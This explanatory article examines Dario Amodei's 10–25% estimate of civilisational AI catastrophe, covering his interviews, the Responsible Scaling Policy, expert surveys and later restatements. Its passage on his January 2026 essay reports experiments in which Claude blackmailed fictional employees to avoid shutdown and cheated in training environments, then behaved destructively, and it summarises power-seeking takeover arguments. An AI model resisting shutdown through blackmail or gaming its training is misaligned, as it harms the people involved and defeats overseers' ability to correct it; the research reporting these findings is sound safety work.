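# Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of AI catastrophe

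## The October 2023 interview on OpenAI, scaling and Anthropic's strategy

In a podcast interview released on 6 October 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *AI Kills Us All*, in the technology newsletter Newcomer, had quoted the figure by 17 October. People in the field informally call a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a disaster for humanity a p(doom). Speakers differ on what counts as doom. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains it as AI destroying humanity, which is narrower than what Amodei described in 2023. When Axios asked him for his number, he said he hated the term.

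Amodei moved from biology to AI, starting at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014. He later joined OpenAI, where he co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other people from OpenAI. By autumn 2023 the company had a chatbot, Claude. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported that Amodei had raised $450 million for Anthropic. TechCrunch had seen an investor pitch that proposed spending a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best models of the time.

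His interviewer, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies at Redpoint Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The episode notes for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) list a running time of 1 hour 49 minutes and place the question about the probability of catastrophe at 1:38:03, in a chapter lasting under three minutes. Most of the rest of the conversation was about OpenAI, Anthropic's business and what Amodei expected of the next few years. Redpoint also released the interview on a sister podcast, as Unsupervised Learning's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*, where the same question comes at 1:37:23.

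### Joining and leaving OpenAI

The longest chapter runs thirteen minutes and begins with how Amodei joined OpenAI. In his other 2023 interviews, he attributed his departure to technical convictions. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) is the transcript of a conference interview from that July, in which he describes a group inside OpenAI who held two beliefs more strongly than their colleagues did. They thought that putting more computing power into language models would keep improving them almost indefinitely. They also thought that scaling does not determine a model's values, so safety work had to go along with it. The members of this group trusted one another and left to build a company on both ideas. Matuschak (2023), in *Anthropic AI*, records Amodei giving a similar account, again without criticising anyone at OpenAI. He said they had been making a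 focused bet inside a larger organisation and wanted one that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

By March 2025 he was blunter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said OpenAI's leadership had not taken safety seriously. In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him what had really happened. He answered in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that there were disagreements about safety, but that these alone would not have made him leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it is hard to stay when you find that you can't trust someone, that their values are not what they claim, and that you are seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Business Today (2026) reported the remarks.

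The accounts can both be true, but in 2026 Amodei called the reason he gave in 2023 insufficient. He had obvious reasons to be tactful in 2023 and blunter later. Six weeks after the Bartlett episode, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid. Altman was back within days, but the accusation was now public. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also fierce competitors, which gave Amodei a motive to tell the story more harshly. Still, he probably didn't invent the harsher version later. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that before leaving the company, he and others complained to board members about Altman's behaviour. She also reports that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed, which he partly admits in his remark about making all the strategic decisions.

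### Why he tied scaling to safety

Bartlett next spent six minutes on whether scaling and AI safety are intertwined. Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Amodei's answer, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports from a 2025 interview, is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of safety research.

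The history partly supports Amodei. In 2017 he and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The program learned to predict people's preferences, then trained on its own predictions. Amodei wanted to use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on a system that could hold a real conversation about human values. The language models of the time were too weak, so he needed bigger ones.

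In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published what bigger would buy. They measured a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and found that it falls as a power law in parameters, data and computing power, provided the other two don't hold it back. For computing power C, spent efficiently, the relation was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

which means that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. That sounds meagre. What mattered was that the line stayed straight across many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate the gain before paying for the training. The formula does not tell anyone which abilities will turn up at a given loss, and it has nothing in it about values. OpenAI followed it to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in turn pushed rival laboratories towards scaling, which is the main charge against this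 whole way of working.

Anthropic's distinctive contribution to safety in 2023 was a training method called constitutional AI, which Amodei explained to the Fortune audience. The developers write a set of principles, and the model answers a question. Another copy of the model then assesses whether the answer follows the principles, and training pushes the model towards answers that do. No human has to rate each reply, and outsiders can read the principles, whereas ordinary human feedback leaves only the average preferences of a few thousand raters. In his demonstration, someone had asked two models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model trained with ordinary human feedback expressed confusion, while the one trained with constitutional AI identified the question as a joke.

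All of this is expensive. Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion on 25 September, eleven days before the episode. Bartlett's chapter on that investment lasts fifteen seconds, and the next lasts a minute and a half and covers the money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had put about $500 million into Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. Amodei has defended taking commercial money by saying that the customers are the right kind. He told Bloomberg in 2026 that consumer products reward a company for holding people's attention, while businesses want a supplier they can trust for years.

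### A pause, and the Responsible Scaling Policy

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bartlett spent two minutes on the idea of a pause. In the Fortune interview, Amodei said that existential risks were real but further off, and that people shouldn't "freak out" about them.

Anthropic's alternative was a pause with conditions attached. On 19 September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous its models' capabilities are, and Bartlett spent seven minutes on it. Anthropic borrowed the layout from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, joins a description of what a model can do to a list of protections:

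- ASL-2 covered the models of the day, Claude among them.
- ASL-3 would start when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what a person could do using a search engine or a textbook, or when it showed early signs of acting on its own. Anthropic would then need security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model, and stronger barriers against misuse by customers.
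- Anthropic had yet to write ASL-4, and promised to do so before any model reached ASL-3.

Staff would test for the danger signs each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. If a model crossed a danger threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training until they were. The policy defined "catastrophic" as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much less severe than a disaster for civilisation.

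In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei said he would not be surprised to see ASL-3 the next year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had not shown that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the flat promise to stop. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it speaks of delaying development if it is ahead of its rivals and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It argued that one company halting while the others carry on makes nobody safer. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in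 2023, when it made the promise.

Amodei has since moved back towards slowing down, but now as something for everyone to do. *The making of Anthropic*, a collection of his recent public remarks, reports that on 12 September 2026 he called for a joint effort to "pace the frontier" without stopping AI progress. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. But these remarks lack the thresholds that let outsiders tell when the old promise had to be kept.

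### The race to the top

The policy was also meant to influence Anthropic's rivals. Amodei calls the idea a race to the top, in which a company competes at the frontier and publicly adopts good safety practices, so that other companies will feel pressure to copy them. Fortune (2025) reports that he contrasts this with a race to the bottom, the worry that competitors will drop precautions to get ahead.

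He explained the mechanism to Bloomberg in more detail in 2026. He said companies follow each other partly out of admiration. For example, Google DeepMind took up interpretability research (working out what goes on inside a model) after seeing Anthropic do it, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made Anthropic want to do something in biology too. Companies also follow to avoid embarrassment. If most of the industry does the right thing, the rest look bad, and in his experience they then do it grudgingly while pretending to do something different. This only works if there are enough trustworthy companies to set the standard, and he was clear that he doesn't think all AI companies are trustworthy.

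Anthropic's strategy worked quickly on paper. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But stopping development is harder to copy than a written framework, and Anthropic in effect said in February 2026 that it could not count on its rivals to stop too.

### AGI, and the forecasts

Bartlett also asked why Amodei dislikes the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Amodei explained his objection most fully in the Fridman interview a year later. He sees progress as a smooth curve, with no particular day on which AGI arrives, and considers the term a buzzword when people talk as though there were one. He has since preferred his own phrase, "a country of geniuses in a data center".

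The next twelve minutes were predictions for 2024 and after. Amodei had been giving rough dates for his forecasts all that summer. He told Fortune's audience that the short-term risks were bias and misinformation, and that in a couple of years, models better at science, engineering and biology would let people do very bad things they could not do otherwise. After that, he said, would come models that act instead of only writing text, and these might be hard to stop or control. He also testified to the US Senate in July. A reader commenting under *AI #27*, a news round-up on the forum LessWrong, corrected an alarmed account of that testimony. According to the reader, Amodei had said that current models were too unreliable to guide anyone to a biological weapon, and that he expected the risk after two to three more years of progress. His best-known forecast of the period comes from an August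 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*.

| Forecast | Source | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In two or three years, a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation | Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2023 | Correct. In November 2024 he was already describing models as approaching PhD level, and they have gone well past that since. |
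| In two to three years, models could help people make biological weapons | Senate testimony, July 2023 | Probably correct about the capability. Anthropic brought in its ASL-3 protections after 22 months. In September 2026 Amodei was still describing biological attack to the UN Security Council as a risk. |
| In a couple of years, models make "very bad things" possible | Fortune, July 2023 | Correct for computer security, perhaps a year late. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and the company withheld it from the public. |
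| Robust regulation takes about two years, so governments should aim at where AI will be by then | Fortune, July 2023 | Partly correct. EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California passed a law that September. At the UN a year later, US officials opposed a global framework. |

He gave no date for models becoming hard to control, so nobody can grade that prediction. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he said the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That seems fair, and if anything the table favours the sceptics of 2023. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on that interview, makes a good objection to his current forecasts: Anthropic doesn't spend as though it fully believed them. The commentator explains that a company growing tenfold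 a year can fail by overextending itself, so some caution makes sense even if it believes the forecasts.

Amodei's biggest forecasting error was underestimating how fast Anthropic's business would grow. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said its revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023 and reached $1 billion in 2024. It grew roughly tenfold again in 2025. Around the time of the share sale, he said he had expected the models to improve on schedule but had not expected the company to grow so fast.

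### Open-source models

Just before the Fortune interview turned to catastrophe, Amodei discussed open-source AI, where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. He strongly favoured this for small models, up to about the level of those available in 2023, because it is good for science. He worried that in two or three years the stakes might be high enough that nobody could keep open-source models safe, but he did not want a ban.

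By 2025 he was calling open source a red herring. His argument was mostly commercial. Downloading a model doesn't let you read how it works, as you can with ordinary source code, and somebody still has to pay to run it, so he cares whether a rival's model is good, not whether it is open. This argument doesn't change the safety worry of 2023. Anthropic could hold back Mythos, for example, and says it lost business by doing so, but a developer who has already published a model no longer has that choice.

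Bartlett then asked for the probability of catastrophe, spent four minutes on misuse, and closed with what Amodei was hopeful about. IBTimes UK quotes Amodei as saying in the interview that AI might cure cancer, lengthen human life, and solve problems like mental illness if people avoid the downsides.

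## What the 10–25% estimate includes and how reliable it is

Amodei told Bartlett that he saw perhaps a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* printed the sentence in full, under a headline about a one in four chance of destroying humanity. IBTimes UK wrote about "destroying the world". Neither phrase appears in the quotation, and both describe something worse than Amodei did.

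The phrase "on the scale of human civilization" indicates the size of the disaster but not its kind. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would surely qualify. A permanent worldwide dictatorship probably would too, even if few people died in setting it up. The word "catastrophically" doesn't narrow the meaning much, since Anthropic's policy from the month before had used "catastrophic" to describe thousands of deaths.

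Amodei's figure combines several dangers, and IBTimes UK quotes him on three of them. One is "something going wrong with the model itself", which people in the field mostly discuss as misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Another is misuse by "people or organisations or nation states". The third is AI "inducing conflict among them", which could happen without misalignment or deliberate misuse. For example, a government might attack a rival because it fears the rival will soon gain a decisive lead in AI. His wording would also cover a society that can't cope with the speed of change. Someone who regards misaligned AI as science fiction could therefore still accept the whole 10–25% because of other risks, such as war and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

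Amodei also put the chance that the technology "is developed and everything goes fine" at 75–90%. That range is safer to read as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for civilisation, because some outcomes would be neither fine nor catastrophic on that scale. For example, he has since warned Axios that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs. The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which nobody develops the technology, so he was presumably assuming that someone would.

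### What the estimate lacks

Amodei gave no deadline. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, warns that people often leave out the time horizon, making their figures hard to compare. For example, if the danger were the same every year, a 25% risk over ten years would mean about 2.8% a year, while the same risk spread from 2023 to 2100 would mean less than 0.4% a year.

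He also did not say how much harm would count as a catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, shows how strongly the estimate depends on this. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

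Amodei didn't divide the total among the different dangers, so nobody can work out how much of the risk should disappear with better alignment research, for example. He also didn't publish a method. In July 2023, Oreskovic reported that he had put the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%". The five-point increase in the upper figure three months later isn't meaningful, because both estimates came from a well-informed person speaking in conversation and probably mean something like "one in six, give or take". If he considered every value between 10% and 25% equally likely, he should bet as though the answer were 17.5%.

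### How separate risks combine

Some invented figures show how several modest risks can add up to a total like Amodei's. Suppose that misalignment has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, misuse 8%, and conflict provoked by AI 7%. If these are independent, civilisation comes through only by escaping all of them, so the chances of escape multiply:

1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.93) ≈ 0.187

The combined risk is about 18.7%. Adding the risks gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures where more than one disaster happens. A person can think each disaster is unlikely and still reach an estimate in the middle of Amodei's range.

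The risks are not independent. A race between companies, for example, could leave a laboratory with both a poorly understood model and poor security. One disaster can also set off another. Thieves could steal a model and use it to attack a power grid, and the victim might blame a foreign government. Preventing one disaster can also make another more likely. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described a tension between taking the time to build AI safely and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states.

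So the separate figures don't determine the total. With 5%, 8% and 7%, the total could range from 8%, if the smaller risks occur only in futures where misuse has already caused a catastrophe, to 20%, if no two ever occur together.

Shared causes also mean that an estimate made before anyone knows how fast AI will improve should change a lot once they find out. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the risks are 9%, 15% and 13%. If it is slow, each is 1%. In either case, the risks are independent of one another. The averages are still 5%, 8% and 7%, and the overall total barely changes, at 17.8%. But the total is about 33% if progress is fast and 3% if it is slow.

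The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters disagreed about the extent of such connections. Those who attributed most of the century's catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so connected to every other danger that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks on their own.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Extinction is only one way for civilisation to go catastrophically wrong, so Amodei's probability of extinction can't be higher than his 10–25%, and it could be far lower. Newspapers and websites often list his figure beside other people's estimates of human extinction, as though they all measured the same risk. The episode notes for The Logan Bartlett Show list a separate chapter, "Will AI destroy humanity?", which lasts 35 seconds and comes nearly forty minutes before the question about catastrophe.

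One person's estimate can vary widely depending on which outcomes it covers. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" by then at 46%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book against building superintelligence.

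The gap was wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. According to PauseAI, its domain experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction through AI at 3%. There is no evidence that Amodei divides his estimate in the same proportion, but if he did, his figure for extinction would be roughly 2.5–6%.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is a much more alarming claim than Amodei's, although the number looks like the bottom of Amodei's range. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against direct comparison for this reason. It groups people by whether they think humans can keep control of AI from outside, and it marks those who lead or co-founded companies building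 the most advanced systems as having a conflict of interest. This description fits Amodei, but the conflict could push his estimate either way, since a high number makes his product sound powerful and a low one makes it sound safe.

### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members as coming from industry, academia and policy. The institute asked them to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

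The older figures are now mostly of historical interest. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their results for one of several versions of the question and compares them with answers from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

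| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| The Harvard audience, before the event | Over two years after the 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment of humanity because of AI | In the 40–60% band |
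| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment because of AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| The tournament's domain experts | June–October 2022 | An AI catastrophe by 2100, also with the 10% threshold | 12% |
| The tournament's superforecasters | June–October 2022 | The same | About 2% |

AI at the end of 2026 is already well beyond a capable assistant, so the panel's 10% for rapid progress is a better comparison than its 2%, and it matches the bottom of Amodei's range. The panel counted only deaths, whereas Amodei would presumably include a loss of freedom or control that left most people alive, so someone who agreed with the panel would be expected to give a somewhat higher number for his definition. Under rapid progress, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds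 of the total risk to AI.

Amodei's range is above the median of 5% among researchers surveyed in 2023, but its middle is close to their mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. His view was therefore common among researchers even then, though not typical.

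The Harvard result is the weakest evidence in the table. People who choose to attend an evening event on AI risk are likely to be worried already, and the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Still, the median was about ten times that of the researchers, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on who answers.

People who forecast other things well may not forecast AI well. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason not to treat the superforecasters' 2% as the sober estimate, though it doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger, since AI that progresses faster could still turn out to be safe.

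### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20% but has little confidence in that number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In 2024 he had said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, and explained that the lower figure allows for the opinions of other people he respects. That is reasonable, but it means that one well-informed person can honestly give two answers that differ by a factor of three or more. Amodei's 10–25% also looks suspiciously narrow next to the 10–90% range that Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, agreed to in 2023.

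The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the objection most fully, in a 2024 essay arguing that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of past drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from old craters and the laws of motion. An AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so any estimate rests on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't fairly impose burdensome restrictions on people based on a judgement it can't justify to them.

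A forecaster's track record doesn't solve this problem. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it a 0.01% chance, and it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The first estimate is a hundred times the second, yet the difference in penalties would be too small to notice next to the errors both people make on ordinary questions.

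Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general. He co-authored the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose panel also makes predictions that can soon be checked, including one that AI will use 7% of American electricity by 2030.

The objection is right about precision, since nobody has grounds for preferring 17% to 12%. But it applies equally to people who are confident that the risk is tiny, because they have no past cases or accepted theory either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that no objective probability is available but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. Amodei makes a similar argument in his essay, writing that no one can predict the future with complete confidence but that people have to plan anyway.

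How accurate the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A precaution is worth taking, on a simple view of costs and benefits, when

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk the precaution removes, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and c the cost of the precaution. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a precaution costs 1% of L and halves the risk. It pays for itself if p is above 2%. At that price it makes no difference whether Amodei should have said 10% or 25%, and the 5% of the median researcher in 2023 would lead to the same decision. A more expensive measure might pay only above 15%, and then his range gives no answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism bites hardest if the true figure could easily be 0.1%, since even the cheap precaution would then fail the test. That so many specialists independently of Anthropic give figures of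 several per cent or more is some evidence against this, though they have all read the same arguments.

If Anyone Builds It objects to giving a single number for a different reason, although it considers even a 5% chance of killing everyone far too high. One person may say 20% because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe, while another says it because they think people could prevent one but won't bother. If listeners assume that everyone means the former, they may give up on precautions that would have worked. Separate estimates for different responses to the risk would avoid this confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute partly does this by asking separately about slow and rapid AI progress, but its questions don't specify how governments respond. Amodei gave Bartlett a single range, even though his strategy of a race to the top assumes that companies can change the odds.

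## How Amodei has repeated and qualified the figure since 2023

Amodei has restated his estimate at least twice since the Bartlett interview. The numbers have barely changed, but he has described the disaster differently each time and now says much more about how people could lower the risk.

| When | Probability | The bad outcome | Whose words | Causes he gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Amodei's | Faults in the model, misuse, conflict |
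| September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Amodei's | Reportedly autonomous models, national security and jobs |
| June 2026 | 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse" | His interviewer's | The technology itself, in a world of many countries and companies |

### The two 25% figures of 2025

In a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said there was a 20 or 25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years. This figure is easy to confuse with his estimate of catastrophe. Seven weeks later, he said there was a 25% chance that AI goes very badly.

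The July figure is closer to good news for anyone worried about catastrophe. If models stopped improving, most of the dangers he describes would arrive later or never. The two estimates do affect each other, though. Suppose the chance of a stall is 22.5%, and a stall rules out catastrophe. An overall risk of 25% then has to come entirely from the other 77.5% of futures:

0.25 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 0.32

So the risk would be about 32% if progress continues. The actual link between continued progress and risk is looser, since progress could resume after a stall, and models might already be dangerous when the stall began. The two years run until July 2027, but a stall now looks unlikely. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

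Amodei also said in July that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. He thinks slow progress leads to deaths too, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, describes him becoming emotional about the death of his father, who had a disease that became curable a few years later.

At the Axios summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei complained about the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The 25% is the top of his 2023 range, but it probably doesn't mean he had become more worried, since people asked on stage for a single number often pick a round one. Axios noted that he was already on record with 25%, though that earlier figure may just be the 2023 range without its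 lower end.

As in 2023, the two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. The omission matters more this time because "really, really well" describes a much better outcome than "everything goes fine", so many futures could fall short of it without going really badly.

The bad outcome may also have become milder. Amodei reportedly named jobs as one of the dangers, alongside autonomous models and national security. Mass unemployment can happen without a disaster for civilisation, as it did in the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed at the worst point. If mass unemployment is enough for things to go really badly, the 25% covers more outcomes than his 2023 estimate did, and the chance of a disaster for civilisation must be below 25%.

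### The January 2026 essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discussed the odds at much greater length, but in words instead of percentages. He begins by asking people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them, which made a backlash certain. By 2026 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities, even though, he writes, the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. This needn't imply a higher probability, since his estimate had no deadline and a danger can come nearer without becoming more likely.

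He warns that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He then says that if people act decisively and carefully, they can overcome the risks, and that "our odds are good". That phrase is consistent with a 75–90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but also with a 95% chance, and it applies only if people do act decisively and carefully.

Amodei is most specific about misalignment, which he calls autonomy risk. He denies that it is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". Pessimists argue that because gaining power helps with almost all of the many tasks models are trained on, a model could learn to seek power in general, carry the habit into the real world and take control from humans. Amodei objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that it assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's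 researchers find instead that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they train on.

His own argument for concern needs fewer assumptions. He argues that training produces many kinds of strange, unintended behaviour. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, which endangers humanity once models are capable enough. For example, a model might take moral ideas to an extreme and conclude that exterminating humans is justified because they eat animals.

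He supports this with experiments. When Anthropic told Claude in a test that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, Claude cheated in its training environments despite instructions not to, then started behaving destructively in other ways, as though playing a bad character. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome there. Critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei answers that real training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. He adds that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This is a good reply, but it supports the possibility of a disaster much better than any particular probability. Amodei also describes misalignment as having a "measurable probability",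 although nobody knows how to measure it.

The rest of the essay adds to the causes he gave in 2023. He worries more about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize power than about lone attackers, and he lists economic disruption as a risk in its own right. On biological weapons, he would bet against an attack as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of people. Some invented figures show why rare motives don't reassure him. If a million people had access to such help, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack in five years would be

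1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. The weak point is the chance per person, which nobody knows. Amodei himself says the best objection to his view is that few people who want to kill at random would have the patience for a project lasting months.

### The Bloomberg exchange

The figure came up again in Bloomberg's film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, released on 10 June 2026. Emily Chang had interviewed Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent.

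Chang first asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Amodei said he identified more with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. He considered Oppenheimer an example of what should not happen, because he believed AI would end well only if there were checks and balances on everyone powerful.

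Chang then said that Amodei had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10–25%, and asked whether something Anthropic built could cause it. Amodei answered that he certainly hoped not. He attributed the probability to a "very straightforward recipe" of the technology, many countries, and many companies, with new companies appearing if the existing ones left a gap. He said half of Anthropic's work is trying to reduce the risk, but that the risk would never be zero. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash.

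Chang objected that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right," Amodei said. "25% is too high." He added that Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower".

Amodei meant that 25% is too high a risk to accept, not that the estimate was too high. The wording was Chang's, and Amodei neither corrected the range nor objected to "collapse", although collapse is a different outcome from the one he described in 2023. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, could be a catastrophe for civilisation without causing it to collapse. According to the summary published with the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he "reaffirmed" the 10–25%. That word is a little strong, because he still accepted the range as his but gave no sign of having re-estimated it.

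Amodei's explanation had changed more than his estimate. In 2023 he listed ways AI could do harm, and this time he explained why no single company can remove the danger, since others will build the technology anyway. The two explanations are compatible, but he still didn't say how much each danger contributed to the risk.

Some sources also misreport the exchange. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* merges Chang's sentence about the plane and Amodei's reply into one quotation, under a heading about a 25% chance of collapse. A transcript of a reposted copy of the film, *Inside Anthropic*, is dated 11 November 2024. That date must be wrong, because the film covers the Mythos model and Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The transcript is therefore not evidence that Amodei repeated the figure in 2024.

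### Defending his tone

That June, Amodei still described the dangers as getting closer. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks might soon follow the risks to computer security, and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind.

By August, Amodei was defending how he talks about AI's risks. He had already told Chang that his message was "definitely not 'doom is coming'". On 15 August he published a long post on X, a site he seldom uses. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he denied being too negative, pointed to his essays on AI's benefits, and blamed short clips on social media for making him sound gloomier than he is. His answer at the Axios summit was alarming even unedited, though he has a point about the clips.

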